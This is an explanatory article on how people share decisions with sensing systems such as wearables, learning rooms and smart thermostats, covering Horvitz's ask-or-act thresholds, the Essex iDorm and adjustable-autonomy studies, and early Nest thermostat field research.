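# Human-in-the-loop embedded intelligence: how people share decisions with wearables and smart environments

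## What it means to put a person in the loop of a sensing system

Embedded intelligence is artificial intelligence that runs in or through everyday objects, the body or a building, and uses their sensors. Examples include a watch that detects falls, a pump that doses insulin, a thermostat that learns a household's habits and a camera that scans for weapons. Such a system senses, infers something from the readings, decides, acts, and then senses the result. Engineers call this repeating cycle the loop. "Human in the loop" means that a person has some part in the cycle. The term doesn't specify which part, which can range from confirming every action to walking past a camera without knowing it is there.

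### Origins of the field

The oldest name for the field is ubiquitous computing. Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center coined the term in 1988 for a future in which small computers inside ordinary objects would replace the personal computer. In his 1991 magazine article *The Computer for the 21st Century*, he imagined hundreds of machines in a single room, from tabs an inch across to boards the size of a blackboard. Xerox researchers were already experimenting with badges that broadcast the wearer's identity, so that doors opened for the right person and telephone calls rang wherever the recipient was in the building.

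Weiser wanted people to use computers without noticing them, as a practised reader takes in a street sign without any sense of having read it. He compared computers with the motors in a car. A typical shop manual showed 22 of them, and an attentive driver might be able to tell when each one ran, but there would be no point. The comparison works less well for a computer that draws conclusions about people. A system that lowers the heating because the house seems empty relies on a guess, unlike a wiper motor, and residents who have stopped noticing the system will have trouble catching a wrong guess.

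Ambient intelligence is a closely related idea that puts more weight on how a place responds to the people in it. Consultants for the electronics company Philips came up with the term in 1998, and an advisory group to the European Commission took it up. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, written for that group by Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001), describes surroundings that recognise who is present and respond, often invisibly. One of its characters, an office worker named Dimitrios, carries a "Digital Me" in his clothes or body. It answers his calls in an imitation of his voice. When his wife calls, it tries to negotiate a delay, then puts her through once it rates the call as pressing. It also answers a stranger's query about heart medicine without revealing who Dimitrios is. He programmed part of it at the start and trusts it, although he never made the occasional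 updates he had planned.

In *Living with Internet of Things*, Guo, Zhang and Wang presented embedded intelligence as a new research area, but they used the term in a narrower sense. They meant mining the digital traces people leave when they use connected objects to learn about one person's habits, the state of a place or the patterns of a whole city. In one of their examples, a cup with temperature and motion sensors could show whether somebody was drinking from it, carrying it or playing with it. Their definition covers the inference and leaves any action to the applications built on top. The broader sense includes the action, because a wrong guess about a cup does little harm until someone or something acts on it.

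Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, began with computers worn on the body rather than built into a room. In *Wearable Computing*, Mann (2001) gave the name humanistic intelligence to what emerges when a person forms part of a computer's feedback loop and the two become too entwined to treat separately. The computer serves as the wearer's second brain and provides extra senses, while the wearer's mind and body serve as a peripheral for the computer. Mann had by then built and worn such computers for more than twenty years. His EyeTap, worn like glasses, makes the eye work as both a camera and a display, so the wearer continuously sees how the processing changes the image.

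Two of the conditions Mann attached to the idea concern control. The wearer must be able to perceive the device's output more or less constantly, and must be able to take over at any moment, even from an automatic process. His example is a halt button for when an accidental press of Enter opens fifty documents. He also warned against interfaces so clever that they confuse the user, and wanted cause and effect to stay visible. Mann and Weiser both expected a familiar machine to feel natural, but Weiser wanted it to vanish into the background, while Mann wanted its workings to stay visible to a wearer who might need years to master it. Much of the later argument about people in the loop is a version of this disagreement.

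### One turn of the loop

Suppose a thermostat has a temperature sensor and a motion detector. At two in the afternoon, the sensors report 20 degrees and no movement for ninety minutes. The software infers an 85 percent chance that the house is empty. Its rule is to save energy whenever that chance exceeds 80 percent, so it decides to turn the heating down, and it acts by switching off the boiler. Then it senses again. The temperature falls, and an hour later the motion detector registers someone who had been home the whole time.

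The sensors correctly detected no movement, but the system wrongly inferred that nobody was home, because the resident was asleep. When she turns the dial back up, she overrides the system, meaning that she reverses something it has already done. If the software learns from its users, her adjustment also gives it new data.

A person's body can also be part of the loop. In *The Future of Human-in-the-Loop Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirner, Erdogmus and colleagues described a prototype for steering a robotic wheelchair by brain signals, meant for people who can neither move nor speak. A screen shows four flickering checkerboards, three for destinations and one for "stop". When the user looks at one, activity in the visual cortex synchronizes with its flicker, an electrode on the scalp detects the rhythm, and the software identifies the chosen board. The chair then plans its own path around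 obstacles, and the user watches where it goes and chooses again. In an early version, one second of signal was enough to identify the right command more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers' general approach was to leave the top-level decisions to the person and the details to the machine, with a safety check to block commands that make no sense in the physical situation.

### What separates sensing systems from desktop software

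Unlike a word processor, which does nothing until somebody opens it, a sensing system may run day and night, so even a low error rate can produce many errors. A device that draws one conclusion a minute and is right 99 percent of the time is wrong about fourteen times a day, and nobody can review all 1,440 conclusions to find the errors.

The conclusions are also less certain than keyboard input, because one sensor reading can have several causes. A pulse of 120 may come from climbing stairs, fear or fever. Schirner and colleagues put the body's electrical signals at orders of magnitude noisier than those from a keyboard or joystick. They argued that software can interpret these signals only with help from context, for instance by ruling out actions that are impossible from where the robot stands. Some uncertainty remains even with context.

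The person's attention also matters. Someone at a desk is usually looking at the program when it displays a question. Mann started from the premise that someone wearing a computer is busy with something else, such as walking down stairs, and that the device must not disturb that activity. A question that takes a second to answer at a desk may be much more disruptive on a staircase, and a sleeping person cannot answer it at all.

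Other people are usually present too. Desktop software has one user at a time, who has normally chosen to use it, but a microphone in a kitchen also picks up guests. In another scenario by Ducatel and colleagues, a commuter named Carmen finds a shared ride to work because a biosensor in the car has established that its driver does not smoke. The driver has agreed to take a passenger, and matching him with Carmen involves measuring his body.

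### The positions a person can hold

Some researchers have framed the choice as all or nothing. In March 2022, the IEEE's pervasive computing conference, PerCom, held a panel in Pisa titled "Pervasive Autonomy: Humans-in-the-loop or Forget-about-them?" The organisers started from the observation that everyday devices now have enough computing power to pursue goals on their own and in concert with one another, which leaves people out of the decision. They asked about the technical, ethical and legal consequences of giving such systems great and often critical power to decide. The speakers came from responsible AI, self-organising systems, law and embedded computing. Zambonelli, Dignum and colleagues (2022) published a summary of the panel in *Pervasive Autonomy*.

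A designer has more than two answers to this question to choose from. The positions below differ in what they require of the person.

| Position | What the person does | Time | Attention | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Supplies data by moving, speaking or making entries | None, or seconds per entry | Little or none | What to enter, where the system relies on entries |
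| Approver | Agrees before the system acts | One reply per action | An interruption each time | Enough to judge the proposal |
| Holder of a veto | Cancels an action within a set time | A few seconds, at a moment the system picks | Must notice the warning | What will happen if nobody cancels |
| Supervisor | Watches and steps in | As long as the system runs | Continuous | How the system normally behaves, and how to take over |
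| Setter of goals | Chooses targets and limits in advance | Minutes at the start, and again when life changes | None between revisions | How settings turn into actions |
| Checker of alerts | Judges whether an alert is real | Seconds or minutes per alert, at any hour | Readiness for a whole shift | What the real event looks like |
| Bystander | Nothing, though the sensors pick the person up | None | None | Often unaware of the sensor |

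The resident of the cold house could hold any of these positions. If the motion detector is her only contact with the thermostat, she is a source of information. Under approval, she gets a phone message proposing to turn the heating down, and nothing happens until she agrees. Under a veto, she gets a message that the heating will go down in ten minutes unless she objects. The two messages could look almost identical, but if she sleeps through the message, the heating stays as it is under approval and goes down under a veto. Neither default is right in general. A fall alarm that waited for approval would not call for help if the wearer was unconscious, when help is needed most, so watches that call for help use a veto.

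The National Academies in the United States describe a way of controlling unmanned vehicles called management by consent, in which the vehicle's system makes a decision and notifies an operator, who approves it. A scheme that works for an operator on duty may become a nuisance to people in their own homes.

Supervision demands more attention than any other duty, because the supervisor must keep watching the system even though there is nothing to do on most days. Long experience with a machine that is usually right also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept its output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

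Setting goals takes little attention, but the goals can become outdated. Dimitrios gave his instructions once, and his Digital Me went on acting on them long after he had stopped thinking about them. The wheelchair user also sets goals, but sees within moments whether the chair is heading the right way and can choose "stop". Setting goals is therefore safer when the person can see the result quickly and clearly than when a setting stays in force for months.

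People can also move between positions. A design with adjustable autonomy lets the person change how much the system may do without asking. In a scenario by Ducatel and colleagues, a travelling saleswoman named Maria blocks everything except emergency messages before a difficult meeting. This keeps the meeting undisturbed but delays a heart monitor alert that she should rest, which she sees only after she lowers the barrier.

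The person who checks alerts often does not know the person being monitored. The checker may be an employee in a monitoring centre who looks at a picture and decides whether to send someone. Such checkers are prone to alarm fatigue, which means they respond more slowly or weakly because they receive many alerts that need no action.

Bystanders have no function in the loop, and designers easily overlook them. In *University of Toronto WearComp Linux Project*, Mann objected that "smart" rooms, lifts and toilets typically come from someone other than their occupants, and he cited American patents as examples. One describes an automatic urinal with a sensor placed where most users will not notice it, to prevent tampering. Another describes a system that monitors whether employees wash their hands after using the toilet. A third describes a smoke-detecting camera that can also be used to watch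 the area. Mann argued that even when a sensor is visible, the occupants may not want the same things as whoever controls it.

His remedy was a computer that the wearer owns and operates. This helps the wearer but not the people in front of the wearer's camera, who become bystanders too. Researchers at the University of Oslo (2020) used the phrase "involuntary user" in the themes for a workshop, and asked how to design for the autonomy of a person who does not know an interaction is taking place. Improving the approval message does not solve this problem, because the message goes to someone else.

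### When to ask and when to act

Even when the designer has allowed the system to act and a person is available to consult, the system needs a rule for deciding what to do on each occasion. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed one in 1999. In slides for a 2026 university course, Mutlu still calls it the foundational framework for proactive systems, which offer or give help without being asked.

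Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, developed the rule for LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Horvitz's rule is to work out the expected value of each option and take the highest. For acting, with p as the probability that the user wants the action, the calculation is:

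value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The formulas for doing nothing and for asking also give straight lines when plotted against p. The best choice changes at the thresholds where the lines cross, so the system only has to compare its estimate of p with two fixed numbers instead of repeating the whole calculation each time.

Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −30, a question −1 and silence 0. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, acting is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30. If the system asks and the person answers correctly, it acts only when the action is wanted, so asking is worth 10p − 1. Asking is therefore better than silence when p is above 0.10, and acting is better than asking when p is above about 0.97. The system should stay silent below the first threshold, ask between the two, and act without asking above the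 second. If it couldn't ask, it should act only above 0.75, so the option to ask replaces silence between 0.10 and 0.75 and unprompted action between 0.75 and 0.97.

If the person is busy and the penalty for a question rises to 4, asking is worth 10p − 4, and the limits move to 0.40 and about 0.87. The person hears fewer questions, but the system also acts on weaker evidence than before. At a penalty of 7.5 per question, the middle band disappears. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are concentrating deeply on something else. If being busy also doubles the penalty for a wrong action, to 60, the upper limit climbs back to about 0.93. Whether a busy person should get more or less automation therefore depends on which penalty rises faster, so a designer has to measure both.

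A system can also do harm by staying silent when the need is serious. If failing to act on a real need carries a penalty of 20 instead of zero, asking becomes worthwhile once the probability of a real need reaches just 0.03.

This calculation assumes that the person answers correctly. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong in either direction, because the person is tired, misheard the question or taps "yes" to dismiss it. At the original penalty of 1 per question, the value of asking falls from 10p − 1 to 12p − 4, and the range of p in which the system should ask narrows to between 0.33 and 0.93. This modest error rate weakens the case for asking roughly as much as a fourfold rise in the penalty for interrupting. The calculation should therefore include the approver's knowledge and attention, which the basic version leaves out.

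LookOut had other ways to limit the damage from a poor guess. If the user ignored a question, the program waited for a time that depended on p and then withdrew, treating the lack of response as a no. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, and he used this curve to time the offers. When LookOut could not identify the day, it opened a view of the whole week instead of guessing at an appointment.

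That last technique should be used more often, because it adds an option between asking and acting. A thermostat could lower the temperature by one degree instead of switching off the boiler. Suppose this smaller step is worth 6 if wanted and −3 if not, which gives it an expected value of 9p − 3. For the busy person, for whom each question subtracts 4, the smaller step is better than asking at every probability below 1. The system then does not need to ask. It does nothing below 0.33, takes the smaller step from there up to about 0.87, and takes the full step above that.

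Someone has to supply the values the rule uses. LookOut came with defaults and let users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could say how many interruptions they would accept to avoid a cold bedroom, and in a shared house the answer depends on whose bedroom it is. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p. LookOut's first estimates came from a classifier trained on about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If only one message in twenty in a real mailbox concerns a meeting, a classifier trained this way will tend to give probabilities that are too high, unless someone corrects for the difference or the program learns from its user, as LookOut could.

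### Rare events and false alarms

The same difficulty is much worse for systems that detect emergencies, because emergencies are rare. The figure that matters to whoever receives the alerts is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on both the detector and how often emergencies happen.

Suppose a fall detector catches 95 percent of falls and gives one false alarm every ten days, and its wearer falls once every 100 days. Over 1,000 days, the detector would catch an average of 9.5 of the wearer's ten falls and give 100 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be real. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the device catches 95 percent of falls, even though about ten of every eleven alerts sent to the wearer's daughter would be false.

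Detecting every fall would hardly help her, since it would raise the share of alerts that are real only to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 days would raise it to 49 percent. With the original device, the share would also be 49 percent for a frailer wearer who falls every ten days, but below 1 percent for a healthy one who falls once in 1,000 days. A trial in which volunteers repeatedly stage falls will therefore produce a far higher share than most buyers will see.

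When an alert goes off, the p in Horvitz's rule is the positive predictive value. At 0.09, it is far too low to justify sending an ambulance without asking the wearer first. Under the first set of values above, it is even slightly too low to justify asking, but if a missed fall carries a penalty of 20, the system should clearly ask. However, the value given to asking assumes that the person answers correctly, and a wearer who has really fallen may be unable to answer.

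## The Essex smart room and early tests of how much autonomy people accept

In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Essex fitted out a student bedroom, the iDorm, to see whether a room could learn its occupant's habits without anyone programming it. It had a bed, desk, wardrobe and PC, and it looked like an ordinary study bedroom because the walls and ceiling hid most of the electronics.

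In *Creating an Ambient-Intelligence Environment Using Embedded Agents*, Hagras, Callaghan and colleagues call the software that ran the room an embedded agent. The agent ran on a small processor with four megabytes of memory and read eleven inputs. Some came from physical sensors, including thermometers, light sensors and pressure pads on the bed and the desk chair. Others came from the PC and showed whether the occupant was working, playing music or watching video. The agent controlled a heater, a cooling fan, a blind and six lamps.

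Michael Mozer in Colorado had already used neural networks to control the lighting in an occupied building. That system saved energy but sometimes made the occupant less comfortable. The Essex group put the occupant first. One of its axioms was "the user is king", meaning the agent had to carry out any instruction at once unless doing so compromised safety.

### How the room learned

An electronic key the size of a penny identified each occupant to the agent. For the first thirty minutes with a new occupant, the agent only watched, and then it took over the controls. Each time he changed something during those thirty minutes, it recorded the inputs and stored a rule linking that situation to his action, for instance that the desk lamp goes on when he sits at the desk on a dark evening. The agent could also find the earlier occupant whose habits were most like his and use that person's rules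 for situations it had not yet seen.

The rules used fuzzy logic, in which a situation can match a rule partly. The agent multiplied together how well each input fitted a rule to get the strength of the match, and then took a weighted average:

setting = sum of (match × setting in the rule) ÷ sum of matches

Suppose one rule sets a lamp to 80 percent on dark evenings and another sets it to 20 percent on dark nights. A certain hour counts as evening to a degree of 0.75 and as night to a degree of 0.25, and the room counts as dark to a degree of 0.8. Multiplying these degrees gives a match of 0.6 for the evening rule and 0.2 for the night rule, so the lamp goes to the weighted average, (0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 20) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 65 percent.

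If the occupant found that too bright and chose 30 percent, the agent would dim the lamp immediately. It would then change the outcome of every rule that had contributed to the old setting to fit the new one. Both rules would change, including the night rule, which had contributed little, so a correction in the evening would also affect the lamp at midnight. The agent also did not distinguish between an occupant who always wanted less light and one who had a headache that evening.

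The researchers wrote some rules themselves because an occupant could not easily teach the agent things such as the temperature at which water pipes freeze. These fixed rules covered safety, emergencies and saving energy in an empty room. A complete set of comfort rules would have had 62,208 entries, but the agent had room for 450. When its memory was full, it discarded the rules it used least.

### Five and a half days in the iDorm

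One man lived in the room for 132 hours and used a handheld computer to change whatever he disliked. The agent started with no rules, learned 128 in the first nine hours, and had 280 by the end, less than half a percent of the possible total. Learning slowed sharply after the first day, then jumped between hours 60 and 72, when he took up a new activity. The agent added no rules in the remaining 60 hours. Hagras and colleagues also compared the rules with a journal of his decisions to check that the agent had learned what he intended. They concluded that he had stopped intervening because he was generally satisfied.

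The experiment showed that a very small computer could learn a usable set of rules from one person's behaviour, which nobody had known beforehand. The evidence that the occupant was satisfied is weaker. The agent learned only when he disliked something enough to change it, so it treated the absence of changes as approval. (Horvitz's LookOut instead treated an unanswered question as a no.) An occupant who changes nothing may be content, but he may also be asleep or think a slightly dim lamp isn't worth adjusting. Asking him each evening how comfortable he had been would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

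### Less control, but a preferred service

In 2003, Barkhuus and Dey used mobile phone services to study how people felt about giving up control at three levels of interactivity. At the lowest level, personalisation, users specify in advance how a service should behave in a given situation, such as "stay silent during my Monday meeting". In passive context-awareness, the phone reports what its sensors have found, for example that a meeting seems to have started, and the user decides what to do. In active context-awareness, the phone silences itself.

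The researchers assigned participants to groups by level and asked about their sense of control and their preferences. Participants felt more in control with personalisation but preferred the context-aware services, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Nova (2007), in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that users will accept a great deal of autonomy as long as the application's usefulness outweighs the limited control. Barkhuus and Dey also warned that people who liked an active service at first might become frustrated and eventually turn it off.

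Part of the appeal may be that personalisation requires upkeep. According to the thesis *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users*, phones often ring at the wrong moment because their owners forget to change the settings when their situation changes.

The passive services left each decision to the user, yet people felt less in control with them than when they had written the settings themselves. People's sense of control therefore seems to depend on more than who makes the final decision. It may also depend on whether the user or the phone initiates the decision, or on the fact that the phone tracks its owner.

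Horvitz's calculation can also include the loss of control. In the earlier example, a right action was worth 10 and asking a question subtracted 1. Suppose that acting without asking subtracts 2, even when the action is correct. A correct action is then worth 8 without asking and 9 after asking. Asking is better even when the system is certain, provided that the person is available and answers correctly. The system should therefore always ask people who dislike being bypassed more than being interrupted.

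Barkhuus took a more cautious position in *The Context Gap*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the phone study. The study used technology that had not yet reached the prototype stage, so it could reveal little about months of daily use. Barkhuus argued that sensors can capture a social situation only to a limited extent and that better engineering will not remove this gap. The dissertation therefore recommends that context-aware systems inform people instead of acting for them, and that users describe their own context and define what the application does. Barkhuus also wanted designers to reassess such systems in real surroundings after a period of use.

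### Letting people set the level

Work at Essex on the iDorm's successor started from the idea that the designer should not fix the level of autonomy. In *An Adjustable Autonomy Agent for Intelligent Environments*, Ball, Callaghan and Gardner (2010) redesigned the agent to give every rule a confidence score. The score rises when the agent detects the same action repeated in the same situation and falls slowly over time. A rule affects the room only once its score passes a threshold.

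The group later gave illustrative figures in which a new rule starts at 0.1, gains 0.1 with each repetition and takes effect at 0.9. The occupant would have to dim the lamp in the same circumstances nine times before the agent did it unprompted. This keeps the agent from turning one unusual evening into a habit, but the occupant has to dim the lamp himself for longer.

The score also provides a way to adjust the agent's autonomy. At full autonomy, the agent can raise a rule to the threshold by itself. At high autonomy, it can raise the rule only to 0.75 and needs the user's confirmation to add the remaining 0.15. At low autonomy, the user writes the rules and the agent makes suggestions. With no autonomy, the user writes them alone. Ball and colleagues imagined a mixing desk with separate sliders for heating, lighting, security and so on.

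Under high autonomy, people still give approval, but they approve a rule instead of each action. If answering a question takes one unit of effort and the rule then runs a hundred times, the effort is 0.01 units per use. However, the rule may keep running after the reason for it has gone.

Ball and Callaghan (2011) ran an online survey, reported in *Perceptions of Autonomy*, to find out which levels people wanted. It drew 159 responses over three months. Respondents watched an animated video explaining the four levels. When asked about the levels in general, people rated writing all the rules themselves highest, with over 80 percent calling it useful or very useful. Full autonomy rated lowest, at around 60 percent. The order changed when they were asked about particular jobs in the home. The figures below are percentages of those who answered, excluding the few who said they did not know.

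| Task | User writes rules alone | User writes, agent suggests | Agent writes, user confirms | Agent writes rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13 | 29 | 36 | 20 |
| Heating | 13 | 30 | 39 | 16 |
| Entertainment | 28 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| Security | 13 | 29 | 33 | 24 |
| Energy use | 3 | 28 | 39 | 28 |

No autonomy level was the first choice of more than 40 percent of respondents for any task, so fixing one level for a task would have given most of them a level they had not chosen. Over 80 percent said they would find it useful to choose the level separately for each part of the home.

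The researchers recruited respondents through the university, personal contacts and mailing lists that included computer science groups, and 56 percent had at least some programming experience, so the respondents were not typical householders. They were also judging homes they had seen only in a cartoon. The reversal within a single questionnaire suggests that their opinions were far from settled.

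The group then let people try the levels of autonomy in the iSpace, a two-bedroom flat full of sensors at Essex. *Explorations of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2012) reports the results in terms such as "many" and "some" instead of counts, but it also gives people's reasons. Many participants would let an agent run the lights and air conditioning, because the routine is simple and mistakes hardly matter. Many would not give an agent much control over the curtains, which might open at an embarrassing moment. They also wanted to keep control of entertainment, because what they watch or listen to depends on their mood. People worried much less about control when the agent asked them to confirm each rule. Participants liked that it "put it in writing first", although some expected to tire of its suggestions.

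Other people in the home also complicated the choice of autonomy level. Many participants wanted to lower the agent's autonomy when visitors came, because their usual routines might be inappropriate then and the agent might learn from the guests. One participant saw full autonomy as a way to check how much television the children watched, which would shift control from the children to the parent.

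Callaghan (2013), in *Intelligent Environments*, adds that the same person may want more or less help depending on mood, health and age, and that some people enjoy arranging their homes themselves. An agent also predicts regular behaviour better than spontaneous behaviour, so a level of autonomy that works on ordinary weekdays may be a nuisance on holiday.

These are good reasons to doubt that one fixed level can suit everyone, but they do not show that people would use the sliders well. Five tasks with four levels each allow 1,024 combinations, and someone who forgets to silence a phone may also forget to lower the autonomy setting for the curtains.

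### A pendant and an emergency exit

Two other proposals let the system act first and focus on making it easy for the person to step in. *The Pendle*, by Villar, Kortuem and colleagues, describes a pendant that divides the initiative between its wearer and the room. The music version stores the wearer's tastes as a list of artists, albums and genres, each rated from 1 to 10. The pendant transmits this list every five seconds, and a music service in the room chooses something suitable. Shaking the pendant from left to right rejects a track, shaking it the other way approves it, and either gesture updates the ratings. Taking the pendant off stops the transmission.

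The iDorm had to infer what its occupant liked from his behaviour. The Pendle avoids much of that guesswork because the wearer states his preferences and carries them with him. His list of preferences doesn't need to include his name, so the room can serve him without knowing who he is. But a second version selected news for large screens in a shared lounge, where anyone nearby could see what interested the wearer. Villar and colleagues deliberately did not address what happens when two people want different music. They built both versions as demonstrations and did not compare them with ordinary controls.

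Albrecht Schmidt, who worked on the Pendle, later developed a more general approach with Thomas Herrmann in *Intervention User Interfaces* (2017). They start from the experience of airline pilots. People find it difficult to monitor an automatic system for hours and then react in a crisis, and there is little point in watching while everything goes as they wish. Schmidt and Herrmann instead propose interfaces that let people intervene, and they define an intervention as a user's action that diverts a running automated system from its preset behaviour.

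The owner of a motion-sensor light, for example, configures it by choosing how dark it must be before the light comes on and how long the light stays on. Keeping the light on longer for one evening is an intervention and should not change the configuration. The iDorm's agent did not distinguish between the two, and changed its rules after every override. Schmidt and Herrmann would let repeated interventions prompt either the system or the user to change the configuration.

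Schmidt and Herrmann want interventions to have time-limited effects and be easy to end. They cite truck drivers who switch off automatic distance braking, forget to switch it back on and regularly cause accidents. Their design principles also require that people can predict what the system will do, see when they can intervene, try out an intervention safely and reverse its effects.

Two of the principles conflict. The interface should demand little attention, but people also need to know what the system is doing and who is in charge of what. A person who never looks at the system will not notice when to intervene, even if the button for doing so is well designed. Schmidt and Herrmann recognise this dilemma, but they offer design principles without an experiment to show how much information is enough.

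### Feeling in control and being in control

Much of the evidence on acceptance consists of what people said about control, which can mislead. If a fault disconnects a thermostat from the boiler but its dial still turns and lights up, its owner may feel in control until the weather turns cold. An occupant may also resent a safety rule that keeps the heating on against his wishes, even though he benefits because it stops the pipes from freezing.

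A person has actual control only if they can change what the system does soon enough to matter, and the change has the effect they intended. The iDorm responded at once, but a correction made one evening could also change what it did on other evenings, in ways the occupant never asked for. He would have had trouble foreseeing these changes, since the researchers had to write a program to turn the stored rules into readable text.

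Erickson (2002), in *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*, had warned about this difficulty with the example of a car that locks its own doors. An extra rule might prevent one mishap, but an active dog or toddler inside could still cause the doors to lock at a bad moment. As designers add rules for such cases, the system becomes harder to understand, and people lose some control over what happens around them. This loss is easy to miss because each rule may be an improvement by itself.

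People can have full control of a device and still be badly served by it. The owner of a heater that follows every instruction, for example, may pay too much because she doesn't know that a different schedule would keep her just as warm for less. A system that chose the schedule for her might leave her better off but reduce her sense of control. Whether she would accept this depends partly on whether she can check the saving and partly on how much she values deciding for herself.

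How much control people feel they have is still worth measuring, because those who feel they lack it may switch the system off, as Barkhuus and Dey feared. But a study should also record how often people try to correct the system, how often the correction works, whether they can predict what the system will do next, and what temperature or bill they end up with. Collecting this evidence requires time in occupied homes, and later field trials of automatic tariff switching moved the research there. The same measures would suit today's smart glasses that offer unrequested help, because a wearer who dismisses few suggestions may have stopped paying attention to them.

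## Thermostats and electricity tariffs that act for the household

In October 2011, Nest Labs began selling a thermostat that wrote its own heating and cooling schedule. It cost $249 in the United States, where an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call it the first mass-market US thermostat to use machine learning. According to Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), many owners of programmable thermostats never enter a schedule, or abandon it when their routine changes and hold one temperature all day. A thermostat that learned from its users would spare them the programming, as the iDorm's agent had done for one man in one room.

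### How a thermostat learns

The thermostat measures the room temperature and has a motion sensor. It learns mainly from the temperatures people set by turning its ring or using a phone app. Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* describes how the older models do this. From the first day, the thermostat adds each temperature that someone chooses to its schedule. After about a week, only a pattern of at least two similar changes alters the schedule. Changes on a Monday and Tuesday alter every weekday, changes on two Mondays in a row alter every Monday, and changes on a Friday and Saturday alter all seven days.

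The thermostat infers absence separately. After about two hours without movement, the first model switched to an energy-saving temperature that the owner had set. It could therefore switch while someone was working upstairs. Engadget's *Nest devices get better at knowing when you're home* (2016) reported that Nest added phone location to the motion data after complaints of this kind. Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist* explains that the app draws a large zone around the home and receives a notice only when a phone enters or leaves it. A resident who visits the neighbours may therefore still count as at home, and only the motion sensor can detect a guest whose phone isn't registered.

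As in the iDorm, a manual change is both a command and training data. Nest Labs describes every interaction as a way for users to communicate the temperature they prefer at that time and day, and counts a lack of interaction as a sign of satisfaction. But a person who turns the ring to warm the room now may have no preference about the temperature at the same time next week.

For example, a couple normally let their house cool to 17 degrees at ten in the evening. When friends come to stay and everyone sits up late, the couple turn the heating up to 21 at ten on Friday and Saturday. Under Google's rules, those two changes alter the schedule for all seven days, so the house keeps warming up at ten after the friends leave. The couple notice on Monday and turn the heating down that evening and the next, but this corrects only the weekdays, and the house warms up at ten again on Saturday.

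Requiring two changes prevents a single unusual evening from altering the schedule, but visits, illnesses and heatwaves often last longer than one evening. Requiring nine repetitions, as in the Essex group's illustration, would have prevented the weekend from altering the schedule, but it would have made the thermostat much slower to learn a real change of routine.

### What early owners did

In 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, ten of which also kept a diary for three weeks. Most people liked their learning thermostat overall, largely because they could read its display and control it from a phone. They disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours. Eight said the learning didn't work well.

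One man was satisfied with his thermostat in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat then repeated the change every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. He could still change the temperature by turning the ring, but he had no way to enter the reason for the change.

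Errors in detecting whether anyone was home were just as troublesome. Another man was working at home when the room reached about 80 degrees Fahrenheit because the thermostat had registered him as out. He switched off the absence detection but, unsure that this would work, walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy at some point because the thermostat failed to detect that they had left.

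Some owners began to deliberately limit their corrections. One erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and afterwards changed the temperature no more than three times a day, to give the thermostat less to learn. He had bought it to save himself this kind of effort. An average household would probably have found the thermostat's learning harder to manage, because these owners were unusually capable. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostats, 18 were men, and many worked in software.

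In 2014, Nest Labs redesigned how its thermostat learns and tested the new version in a six-week trial. Users of the new version adjusted the temperature 8 percent less often and edited the schedule 31 percent less often than users of the old one. The company took this as evidence of a better fit, which is plausible, although people also make fewer adjustments when they give up. The accompanying survey suggests that stated preferences can be unreliable. The company told everyone that they had the new version but gave half of them the old one. In that half, 36 percent said they preferred the "new" learning, compared with 46 percent of those who actually had it.

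Nest Labs also reported heating savings of 19.5 percent in a simulation. The baseline was a thermostat held constantly near the top of each user's own temperature range, so a household that already turned its heating down at night should expect to save less.

### Marking an exception

Yang and Newman proposed letting users flag a change as an exception, which the thermostat would carry out but not learn from. Normal changes would still train the schedule without any extra effort. But they cautioned that people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional. The couple with guests would know, but someone who feels cold on the first day of an illness might not.

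A British field study included a button of this kind. For *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) put thermostats in 30 homes for four weeks in early 2015. Energy prices changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence, following past prices on the British electricity market. The researchers deducted each household's heating costs from a £100 budget, and the household kept what was left.

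The researchers compared three designs. With the manual design, people used sliders to set the temperature they wanted at each price level. The direct learning design built a model of how each household traded comfort against price, and moved at once to the temperature the model recommended. Because the model treated each input as noisy evidence, a user might have to press the button several times to gain half a degree. The indirect design also learned from each change, but it gave people the temperature they asked for and returned to the model's recommendation after an hour. All three had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour and was not used for learning.

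The study found no significant differences between the designs in how people used them, how they responded to prices or how much they saved. However, it had only about ten homes per design, and these varied widely in insulation and habits, so it could have missed a real effect. In interviews, everyone was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices, and people said they used the boost button for exceptions such as unusually cold mornings. Some also pressed it because energy was cheap, which is the kind of response to price that the learning designs were meant to model. An exception button keeps misleading data out of the model only if users and designers agree on what counts as an exception.

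The learning designs had a more basic fault, because they related temperature only to price. If someone turned the heating down at bedtime while energy was cheap, the model would record a preference for cool rooms at low prices. One woman came home to an overheated house and guessed correctly that the thermostat had learned to keep it warm at that price. Several others wrongly thought it was learning the time of day, so they could not have taught it well.

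### Suggesting a schedule

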